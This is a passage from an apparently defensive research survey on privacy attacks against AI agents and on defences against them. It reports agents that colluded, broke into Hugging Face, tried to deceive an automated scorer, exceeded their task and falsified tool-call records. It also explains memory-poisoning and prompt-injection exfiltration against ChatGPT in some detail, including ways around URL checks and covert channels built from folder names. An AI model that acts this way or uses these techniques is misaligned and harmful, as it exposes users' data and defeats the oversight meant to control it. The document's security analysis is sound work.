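The agents on the Microsoft platform could message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies an infection that needs no messages between agents and no shared memory. Each person in the study has a separate assistant with a fully isolated memory, and the infection travels in the files that people exchange for work.

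An attack of this kind combines memory poisoning with the removal of private data, and proceeds in a cycle:

1. The attacker plants instructions in a file, such as a report, and a user asks their assistant to read it.
2. The assistant saves the instructions to its long-term memory. They consist of the attacker's goal and a rule for passing it on.
3. In a later and unrelated task, the assistant writes a new file. Following the stored rule, it includes the attacker's goal and sends the file to a service that the attacker runs.
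4. The service inserts a fresh copy of the full instructions and returns the file.
5. The user shares the file with a colleague, whose assistant reads it and saves the instructions in turn.

At the clinic, a doctor's AI assistant might pick up the attacker's instructions from a referral letter and put them into a discharge summary, which then infects a nurse's AI assistant at another practice. The attacker would also receive the summary. Between 96% and 100% of the infected assistants sent files to the attacker's service.

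The paper states at one point that the upload is not an exfiltration attack, because the assistant reads the file back and continues to use it. But the service still receives the file's contents, and the paper elsewhere lists this among the dangers. The uploads are files that the assistant writes, not its memory as such. These files can contain private details from its memory, but the upload rate doesn't measure how often they do.

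The researchers built 36 simulated workplaces and private groups with 3 to 12 people each. They ran the assistants on OpenClaw and started each run with one infected file. Infection from that file is hop 1, infection from a file that the first infected assistant wrote is hop 2, and so on.

| Model | Assistants that saved the attacker's goal | Assistants that also saved the rule for passing it on | Runs that reached hop 2 | Runs that reached hop 4 |
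|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

Many runs ended while the infection was still spreading, so the researchers also estimated how far it would have travelled with more time. In their simplest model, the probability of reaching hop h is

S(h) = S(1) · pʰ⁻¹

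where p is the probability that a chain continues for one more hop. For GPT-5.6 Luna, S(1) is 0.80 and p is 0.71, so about 0.80 × 0.71³ = 29% of runs would reach hop 4, and the share halves roughly every two hops. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, p is 0.98, so the infection would hardly fade at all.

Assistants that read an infected file usually adopted the goal, in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and in all cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They came across infected files less often, because infected assistants often left the instructions out of the files they wrote. The spread therefore depends largely on which files people share. In a simulation with 30 people, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing one assistant's memory doesn't end the outbreak, because the next infected file can restore the instructions.

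### How far the memory-hopping results carry

The attacker's service makes the infection much more durable because it repairs the instructions at every hop. The researchers also tested the infection without the service, on assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not one of the four models attacked in the main test. The infection reached hop 2 in 30% of runs, and on average 21% of the assistants saved both the goal and the rule for passing it on. It failed mainly because assistants that had saved the instructions left them out of files they wrote. This happened in 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. Without the service, the attacker also receives no files unless the goal itself includes sending data.

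Most of the goals in the main test were harmless, such as a preference for a brand of drink. The infection spread less when the researchers replaced them with security-critical goals, some of which involved sending out data. The share of assistants that saved the goal fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers also had to tune the instructions to each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about 20% of runs reached hop 2. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, but they didn't verify this, and they didn't test the strongest models available.

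The assistants in this attack don't collude. None of them has a channel to another or any sign that another is infected, and each acts only when its own user gives it a task. Passing through many agents still makes the attack stronger, because it yields files from people whose assistants the attacker could never have contacted.

### Unprompted collusion

Agents might also begin to collude without an attacker. *Colosseum* (2026) tested this in cooperative tasks. The researchers gave two agents ordinary instructions and a secret channel, and compared their behaviour with a control in which all agents used one public channel. In another condition, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

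The pair gained an advantage over the control with 57.89% of the models when given ordinary instructions, and with 78.95% when instructed to favour themselves. A separate judge rated the pair's behaviour as clearly more collusive with only 10.53% of the models under ordinary instructions, compared with 78.95% under instructions to favour themselves.

The researchers conclude that unprompted collusion is more hidden. But they counted any advantage above zero, and if the secret channel had no effect, about half of the models would still land above zero by chance. The 57.89% figure is close to half, so it is weak evidence that ordinary agents collude when they get the opportunity.

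Simulated markets provide stronger evidence. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had agents compete in two-seller markets while another model repeatedly improved the sellers' shared strategic guidance. The sellers developed stable tacit collusion, coordinating without an explicit agreement, and they also colluded in markets that were not used in the optimisation. Sharing guidance may have made collusion easier, and independent companies would not normally give their agents the same advice.

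None of this evidence concerns collusion over private data. The sellers in Tian's markets coordinated their behaviour as competitors, and the pairs in *Colosseum* sought a higher reward. The agents on the simulated social network disclosed private data unprompted, but at most they imitated each other and had no common aim. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which the next section covers, involved much larger unprompted coordination, but it began as an attack on computer systems.

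Two of the clinic's agents could conceivably learn to exchange records that neither should see because doing so helps them finish their tasks sooner. Their message log might look the same as ordinary oversharing. One way to tell collusion from oversharing, based on the method used in *Colosseum*, is to check whether the agents exchange more private data on a secret channel than on one that other agents can read.

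## Which of these attacks have occurred outside the laboratory?

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on agents they had set up themselves, with invented records. These tests show how an attack works, but a finished product may have safeguards that the test agent lacked. Product demonstrations and incidents are stronger evidence that an attack works outside the laboratory. In a product demonstration, a security researcher attacks a live product, normally with their own account as the victim. This proves that the flaw existed in software the public was using, although nobody loses any data. In an incident, someone gains unauthorized access to a real victim's data or systems.

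Some tests from earlier sections were demonstrations on actual products, including the extraction of files from 25 custom GPTs and the runs of SPORE on two commercial platforms. Three other tests used ChatGPT's long-term memory.

### Persistent exfiltration through ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his blog Embrace The Red. A user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains hidden instructions. ChatGPT follows them and saves a memory containing an instruction to send the attacker everything the user types and every reply ChatGPT gives. Since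 memories carry over to new conversations, the copying continues in later sessions.

The data left the app through images. To display an image, an app requests it from a web address, and the planted memory made ChatGPT include the user's text in that address. The user didn't notice because the image was invisible. This attack uses memory poisoning to exfiltrate data, and the attacker obtains the user's later conversations, whether or not they also obtain older records from the store.

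OpenAI had known about the image route since April 2023. In December 2023 it added a check on web addresses, but only to the web version of ChatGPT. The iOS app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps were later released with the same vulnerability. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the full theft in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

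The fix made it harder to send data out of ChatGPT, but Embrace The Red warned that web pages could still write to its memory and that the address check still let some information through.

### An attack through ChatGPT's browsing model

*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques. ChatGPT by then delegated much of its web browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversations. A hostile web page could take over SearchGPT but could not get private data from it.

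Tenable got around this separation by making SearchGPT end its summary of a page with instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT treated the summary as part of its own conversation and followed the instructions. A display fault hid them from the user. The instructions could also make ChatGPT save a memory that leaked private information with every later response. Tenable got the data past OpenAI's address check by using links on a domain the check trusted, with a different link for each letter.

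The victim only had to make an ordinary request. In one test, Tenable's researchers left instructions in a comment on their own blog and asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. In another, they built a website about their team under an unusual name, and ChatGPT found the site when they asked about the team. Tenable warns that hundreds of millions of users could be vulnerable, but the unusual name made the second test easier. To reach many people, an attacker would need ChatGPT to choose their site over established ones on a popular subject.

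According to Tenable, OpenAI fixed some of the flaws, but several of the demonstrations still worked on ChatGPT 5. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* also reports that the fixes were incomplete. Tenable illustrates the memory attack only on the older GPT-4o, so the evidence that it worked on GPT-5 is weaker.

The attack also shows one model deceiving another in a commercial product. SearchGPT acted as a compromised peer, so this wasn't collusion. The most similar case from the previous section is Microsoft Research's test in which one agent used a friendly questionnaire to get medical details from another. That test ran on an internal platform, so it falls between a laboratory experiment and a product demonstration.

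### An attack through connected accounts

Users can connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on these connections, which the security company reported to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim next asks ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT reads the email, follows the instructions and sends out private data. The data is sent from OpenAI's servers before the victim sees any answer.

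To stop this kind of theft, OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from adding text to web addresses, so it couldn't put private data into them. Radware evaded this restriction much as Tenable had, with a ready-made address for each letter and digit. Two other restrictions were meant to stop an attack from persisting through memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service in a chat, it couldn't use its memory in that chat, and it couldn't open an attacker's web addresses stored in its memory. But it could still read its memory first and then use a connected service.

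Radware used a shared file to plant two memories. One made ChatGPT look up an email from the attacker before every answer and follow the instructions in it, so the web addresses could be in the email instead of the memory. The other made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned, so more private data would accumulate in memory the longer the attack lasted. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

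The attack could also spread from one victim to others. ChatGPT sent addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. In the memory-hopping experiment described earlier, by contrast, infected assistants passed the instructions on in files they wrote.

Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports, reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware reports a 100% success rate for one version but doesn't give the number of attempts.

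| Finder | Date | Data at risk | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger | Reported June 2024, published September 2024 | Everything typed and answered in later sessions | Closed the image route in the macOS app in September 2024; web pages could still plant memories |
| Tenable | Published November 2025 | Memories and chat history | Fixed some flaws; several demonstrations still worked on ChatGPT 5 |
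| Radware | Reported September 2025 | Connected email and files, chats and memories | Fixed in December 2025, according to Radware |

All three attacks needed a way to write to the memory and a way to get data out. OpenAI mostly worked on blocking the second, and researchers later found new ways to get data out. A similar attack could therefore succeed again if outside content can still write to the memory. Tenable and Radware sell security products, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, but OpenAI's fixes confirm that at least some of the flaws were real.

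None of the three finders reports a real victim. A victim would be hard to spot, because ChatGPT can keep answering normally while the data is being exfiltrated.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model, trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

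Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store, called Artifactory. In May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it needed, and other agents began to leave notes too. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory. It took the store offline and repaired it, but the incident managers did not realise how important the notes were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

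OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

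Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the vulnerability they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without it. But they assumed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, and hoped to learn how the scorer worked from other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face.

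The attack developed over four days:

- **10 July:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- **11 July:** An agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return some of its own files, including credentials. Hundreds of agents joined in, and by the afternoon one of them was running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **12 July:** Agents obtained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure and copied private data.
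- **13 July:** Agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft change to it, which never reached a release. Hugging Face cut off their access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, when the company still didn't know which model was behind it. By then, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. It stopped the ExploitGym tests and had shut down the research model by the end of the month.

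The attribution is well supported. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after noticing the theft. Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store during its investigation.

### The data the agents reached

OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories, rows from private datasets and files from CyberGym, another security benchmark. The CyberGym files included a 731 MB file from a user's account and a 16 MB archive, which an agent encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset. A different agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Such a copy can extend the breach, since other people may find the data before anyone removes it.

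Hugging Face's first announcement mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and the company was still checking whether customers were affected. According to a later statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and the only customer records they read were operational metadata about searches on the dataset server.

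These findings depend on the logs the company examined. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that finding no bulk extraction in those logs doesn't prove that no data was taken. Still, Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately at first, and both describe a narrow selection of data, mostly related to the benchmarks.

### Whether the agents colluded

The agents colluded by the definition used here, because they coordinated to obtain credentials and private files they were not entitled to. They assigned work to each other, agreed on signals for stopping an action, and shared stolen credentials. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents with little budget left to run experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. They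 acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the other agents.

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* also calls this collusion, though its headline refers to the cheating. The definition doesn't depend on whom the agents were trying to deceive, so it doesn't matter that their target was an automated scorer and not people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated reasons for altering transcripts always concerned the scorer.

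This is much stronger evidence of unprompted collusion than the small effect in the *Colosseum* experiment, but it doesn't show that a clinic's agents would behave the same way. The main model had been trained to collaborate, partly while an earlier message board was in use, and its task was to break into software. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

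It's harder to determine how much the collusion strengthened the attack. *SwarmLeak* found no advantage for four attackers over one with the same budget, but its attackers only pressed a victim to talk. At Hugging Face, agents could build on each other's discoveries. One agent posted working credentials and later discovered how to make the server return its files. Another reproduced the method and posted it for hundreds of others to use. A single agent could not have run some of the experiments, because they required one agent to risk its own task and report the result to the rest.

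Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They caution that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents, which never found a general way to deceive the scorer. No experiment has compared the group with a single agent given the same total budget.

The board also worked as a shared memory. When an agent's environment was reset, the agent lost its recent steps, but its messages remained on the board, where it and other agents could read them. Isolating each agent's memory therefore didn't stop the agents from sharing information, because they could all write to Artifactory.

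### Whether it was a privacy attack

The answer depends on what counts as private information and on how much the attacker's motive matters. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. The two accounts are compatible, since different agents may have had different reasons, but neither describes agents looking for information about people.

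A motive of this kind doesn't make the data less confidential. Someone who steals a hospital's files to learn how its software works has still breached the hospital's confidentiality. The agents deliberately obtained data that its owners had kept private, so the incident was both an attack on confidentiality and a breach. If "private information" includes an organisation's confidential data, it was also a privacy attack.

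If the term covers only information about identifiable people, the case is much weaker. Benchmark files don't normally describe anyone, so theories such as contextual integrity, which depend on whose information is flowing, hardly apply to them. The users' credentials and search records are closer to personal data. The agents also gained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where staff messages could have contained personal details. On the published evidence, however, any exposure of personal data was a side effect.

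The agents took files from an ordinary company's servers by conventional means, such as stolen credentials and software flaws, and did not attack an agent's memory. The incident is therefore a confirmed case of collusion between agents that led to a breach of confidential data, but not of memory exfiltration.

### How reliable the accounts are

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators give the formal start of the period as 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The extent of the security breach was outside their remit. Their work is therefore useful for judging coordination and motive, but the inventory of stolen data comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both have an interest in limiting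 the damage to their reputations.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text. Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that a company with this power shouldn't call the result independent. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data after they pointed out gaps.

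The evidence also has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of this reading. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agents under investigation had falsified tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the falsified calls that the investigators noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden ones. The messages posted on the board provide a second record, so the broad outline of the attack is more reliable than the details of any single transcript.

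### Criminal use

None of these accounts contains a confirmed case of a criminal extracting an agent's memory through its prompts or tools, or setting several agents to collude against another for its private data. The ChatGPT attacks were demonstrations, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without an attacker directing them.

Criminals use AI agents in other ways. Elastic, a security company, compares the Hugging Face intrusion with an espionage campaign and a ransomware case in which agents carried out the work. It describes the techniques as conventional, such as stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. These cases are evidence that people use agents to attack ordinary computer systems, not that they attack an agent to extract the contents of its memory.

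A thief might also not need the newer methods, because ordinary malware can copy the memory files of an assistant such as OpenClaw along with saved passwords. The victim would lose the same private information, but an investigator might record only a malware infection, so incident reports may undercount thefts of agent memory.

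## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

OpenAI's fixes for ChatGPT acted mostly at the point where data left the system. A defence can also act earlier, when an agent reads a record, writes to memory or messages another agent. Acting earlier protects more routes but interferes with more of the agent's ordinary work. Judging a defence therefore requires measuring both how much leakage it prevents and how many legitimate tasks it spoils, which few studies do.

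### Filtering the final answer

An output sanitiser removes sensitive data from an agent's answer before the user sees it. At the clinic, it might delete a diagnosis from an appointment confirmation. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared a sanitiser with four other defences on AgentLeak scenarios that contained no attacks.

| Defence | Final outputs leaked | Internal channels leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
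| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Output sanitiser | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The sanitiser almost eliminated leaks in final answers but had no effect on internal channels, because it processes only the answer. An instruction to protect privacy can reach every agent, yet it reduced internal leakage by only two percentage points. PromptGuard's result is hard to explain, because Meta designed it to detect injected instructions and these scenarios contained none.

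These rates can be used to compare the defences with each other, but not with AgentLeak's main results. In the main results, messages leaked far more often than final outputs, even without an attack, while in this test final outputs leaked more. El Yagoubi and colleagues say they chose tasks for this test that involve more disclosure, which explains the higher rate in final outputs but not the much lower rate inside the system. The comparison also leaves out task success, so we can't tell how often the sanitiser deleted something the user needed.

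Output filters act too late to stop a malicious tool from taking data, because the tool receives the data in its arguments before the agent writes an answer.

### Filtering messages between agents

El Yagoubi and colleagues also built an interceptor that applies the same kind of redaction to messages and shared memory. It masks every field in the vault that the task doesn't require. They tested it on 120 scenarios, split equally between no attack, a weak attack and a strong attack.

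The interceptor reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents had a legitimate need to share data. The sample was small, so the true loss could be from about 1 to 8 percentage points. El Yagoubi and colleagues think a hospital would probably accept a loss of about 5 points but that a company selling a consumer assistant might not.

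A total ban on sharing sensitive data reduces task success much more. In 50 other scenarios, task success under such a ban was between 35% and 65%. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite this result as a drop of 30 to 65 points, but AgentLeak reports the success rate under the ban, not the size of the drop.

The benchmark gave the interceptor a list of each scenario's sensitive fields and of the fields the task needs, so the interceptor didn't have to work out what was private. A real clinic's software would lack this advantage, because real messages contain diagnoses and family troubles in ordinary prose, and no list covers them all.

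### Filtering by recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram's system, RECONS, has to find the sensitive data itself. It also takes into account who will receive each message, since the clinic's billing agent may need an insurance number that the scheduling agent doesn't. RECONS processes a message in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Pattern matching and language models search the message for protected values.
2. **Decide.** The software checks whether the recipient is authorised to have each value it found.
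3. **Transform.** If the recipient isn't authorised, RECONS encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, replaces a name with a pseudonym, or rewrites a sensitive passage in vaguer terms. It deletes the value if none of these works.

Rewriting is the least reliable of these transformations. When RECONS replaced "pending harassment lawsuit" with a phrase about a pending legal matter, its checker still flagged the result as a disclosure. In a trial of 35 passages, 8 failed the check three times, and RECONS deleted the sensitive text from those 8.

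The main test used 405 scenarios, each with six arrangements of agents, and tracked 34,884 occurrences of protected values. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared RECONS with Presidio, an open-source tool that detects fixed types of personal data, and with blanket redaction, which removes every detected value regardless of who receives it.

| Defence | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures preserved |
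|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS let through about as much as blanket redaction but preserved far more of the authorised disclosures. However, the disclosure figures come from only 303 occurrences in 10 scenarios. In the other 395 scenarios, where no disclosure was authorised, the two methods performed almost identically. The 0.0% for no defence also looks like an error, because a system that changes nothing should leave every authorised disclosure readable.

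In 95.5% of the remaining leaks, RECONS never detected the sensitive value, so it never reached a decision about the recipient. It missed facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and internal notes, much more often than names or account numbers. It failed to stop 55.7% of unauthorised disclosures of these contextual facts.

Detection was also weak in tool arguments, through which data can leave the organisation. Before tuning, the pattern-based part of the detector found 85.3% of the formatted values, such as account numbers, in messages between agents, but only 39.2% of those in tool arguments. The execution records also don't include a recipient for tool calls, so RECONS can't apply its recipient check to them. It would therefore protect less well against a malicious tool than its overall results suggest.

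Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule, which withheld a value from an authorised agent if that agent could pass it on to an unauthorised one. In a small check, the rule would have blocked 14 of 17 authorised disclosures, although an agent that can pass a value on may never do so.

The evaluation of RECONS did not measure whether the agents still completed their tasks. RECONS's effect on task completion is therefore less certain than the interceptor's, even though its detection test is more realistic.

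### Refusing to supply the pieces of a secret

A filter that checks each message separately can't prevent compositional leakage. The three answers that let the questioner infer John's possible heart problem were each harmless on their own, so the filter would have passed them all.

Patil and colleagues tested two defences against this. In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and could infer from another answer. In the collaborative defence, the agents pool their records of past questions and answers, then vote on each new question. They refuse to answer if any agent votes to block it. Both defences also give the agents a list of sensitive combinations.

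The table compares these defences with simpler ones. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful scenarios in which the questioner learned nothing, and the second is the share of harmless combinations that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
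| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Several votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Collaborative vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the theory-of-mind defence blocked most harmful inferences but also made the agents refuse more harmless questions. The collaborative vote blocked slightly fewer harmful inferences and didn't reduce success on harmless questions, but it requires several agents to run a model before one of them can answer.

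GPT-5 hardly needed either defence. Given only the list and the history, it blocked 92.1% of harmful inferences with no loss on harmless questions. The other two models were given the same information but mostly failed to use it.

All the defences in the table except step-by-step reasoning require someone to list the dangerous combinations in advance. A clinic could list a few obvious ones, but it probably wouldn't foresee that a blood pressure monitor and an empty claims history together indicate a worried customer. The questioner in the experiment also followed a fixed plan. A real attacker who was refused might continue from another account, and the agents would then need to recognise that both accounts belonged to the same person.

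The collaborative vote creates a new risk because it gives every agent a record of what the others have disclosed. A compromised agent could read the pieces of information in that record without asking for them.

### Limiting what memory holds and returns

Scoping limits which records an agent's search can return, whereas filters act on data the agent has already retrieved. Memory isolation is scoping by user, but software can also scope records by task or tool, so that an agent booking an appointment can't retrieve therapy notes. Lahjouji and Colaco treat this kind of access control as the primary defence because it limits exposure before any leak can occur.

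The software should enforce the scope, since even strong language models handle conflicting permissions poorly, according to benchmarks that Lahjouji and Colaco cite. Scoping doesn't protect a record that the task requires. If the agent needs the diagnosis to choose the right specialist, an attacker's tool can still try to get it during that task. If the scope is too narrow, the agent can't finish the job.

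Provenance is a record of where each memory came from. It helps mainly against memory poisoning, because the software can refuse to treat a note from a web page as an instruction from the user. A false note is easy to distrust if it is labelled "referral letter", but this works only if the label stays attached when the agent summarises that letter together with a doctor's notes. Provenance does not hide a genuine record from someone who asks for it.

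Expiry removes records after a set time, and some designs let old memories fade gradually. A smaller store leaves less to steal, though the benefit may be modest. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a health-records agent, halving the store reduced the number of leaked records by less than a fifth. Expiry also removes useful information, so a clinic could let last year's appointment preferences expire but would need to keep a record of a penicillin allergy.

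Lahjouji and Colaco describe a defence specific to membership inference. Queries that test for one record lie unusually close to a single document, so a monitor can detect and block them. The monitor may also flag queries from someone who has good reason to look up an exact document.

### Why deletion is difficult

If a patient asks the clinic to delete her diagnosis, removing the entry from long-term memory leaves behind any copies in summaries, logs and other agents' memories. The search index may also hold the entry's embedding, from which an attacker can sometimes recover the text. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that deletes or revokes data already written to an agent's memory or index.

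Within one organisation, provenance could make deletion easier if the software recorded every copy and summary made from an entry, because the clinic could then trace them all. Summaries would still be difficult to handle. If one draws on ten patients' records and one patient withdraws consent, the agent would have to rewrite it from the other nine rather than just delete it.

Once data leaves the organisation, the clinic depends on the recipient to handle it properly. A "sticky policy" attaches conditions to the data, such as a deletion date, so that later recipients can check them. This works only if the recipients' software enforces the conditions, and the operator of a malicious tool has no reason to enforce them.

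Encryption partly solves this. If the clinic sends only an encrypted value and keeps the key, it can later make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key. Encryption doesn't help once a recipient has decrypted the value and saved it, or when the recipient needs the real diagnosis to do its work. Preventing an unnecessary copy is therefore much more reliable than revoking it.

### Information-flow control

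Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. The label stays with the data when an agent copies, summarises or combines it. Let ℓ(v) be the set of recipients allowed to receive the value v. If a model reads values v₁ to vₙ and then writes a text y, a cautious rule gives y the label

ℓ(y) = ℓ(v₁) ∩ ℓ(v₂) ∩ … ∩ ℓ(vₙ)

The software sends the text y to a recipient r only if r is allowed to receive every value that the model read, that is, only if r ∈ ℓ(y).

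At the clinic, the rule would work like this:

1. The agent retrieves two records from memory. The patient's preference for mornings has the label {patient, clinic, booking service}, and her diagnosis has the label {patient, clinic}.
2. The model writes a call to the booking service, with "morning, diabetes follow-up" as an argument. The argument's label is the intersection of the two sets, {patient, clinic}.
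3. The booking service is not in that set, so the software blocks the call before any data leaves.

An attacker's instruction can change what the model writes, but not the label that the software attaches. Paraphrasing a diagnosis doesn't remove the label either, because the label applies to everything the model writes after reading the diagnosis, even in code or another language. RECONS, by contrast, has to recognise the diagnosis in the text.

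The same caution makes the rule block some harmless calls. If the model reads both records and writes only "morning", the software still blocks the call because it can't tell whether the diagnosis influenced the text. A designer can avoid this by keeping the diagnosis out of the model's context until a step requires it, or by having a separate model call write the booking request from the time preference alone. Someone may also have to authorise exceptions, for example when a specialist's booking system needs the reason for a visit.

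Ogundoyin and Ikram say that FIDES, one such system, blocks all policy violations on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and fails fewer tasks than simple label tracking. This result on injection attacks doesn't show how many ordinary tasks a clinic would lose under strict labels, and Lahjouji and Colaco's survey includes no measurements of failed tasks either.

### Leakage that builds up over several steps

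Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session. They recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced defence, though they rate it as still emerging.

The argument for labelling data is strongest when the data passes through several steps. If the clinic's agent reads a diagnosis, saves a summary and weeks later sends that summary to another agent, the label can stay attached throughout, whereas a filter on the last message would have to recognise the diagnosis again.

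Combining harmless facts is harder to control. John's customer number, purchases and insurance history might each have a label that allows the questioner to receive them, and then the intersection allows it too. The software would need an additional rule about combinations. For example, it could keep a set H(r) of the categories of data that recipient r has already received. If c(y) is the set of categories in a new message, the software would block the message whenever

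H(r) ∪ c(y) contains a forbidden combination.

If the forbidden list includes the combination "identity, purchases and claims", the questioner could obtain any two of these facts about John but not the third. The record can persist between sessions, so waiting a week wouldn't help the questioner get the third.

Labels don't identify which combinations of facts are revealing, so a person has to specify them, as in Patil and colleagues' defences. The software also has no record of what a recipient has learned elsewhere. An employer who already knows John's customer number needs only the other two facts. Two recipients who secretly share what they receive can assemble the whole combination while each stays within its own limit. The clinic could treat all outsiders as a single recipient, but it would then refuse many legitimate requests.

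The labels may be wrong, and they work only on paths the software controls. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through folder names in a software store before they attacked Hugging Face. A designer who didn't know agents could communicate this way wouldn't have put a check there.

### Detecting an agent that is about to give in

Defences that limit what data an agent can reach or send work whether or not the agents collude. Detection becomes important when agents have legitimate access to data but may misuse it. Raghav had one agent press another for a protected secret, and tested whether an overseer could predict which responses would contain the secret before the agent wrote them.

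The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. From the activations h at the last token of the input, it calculates a score

s = w · h + b

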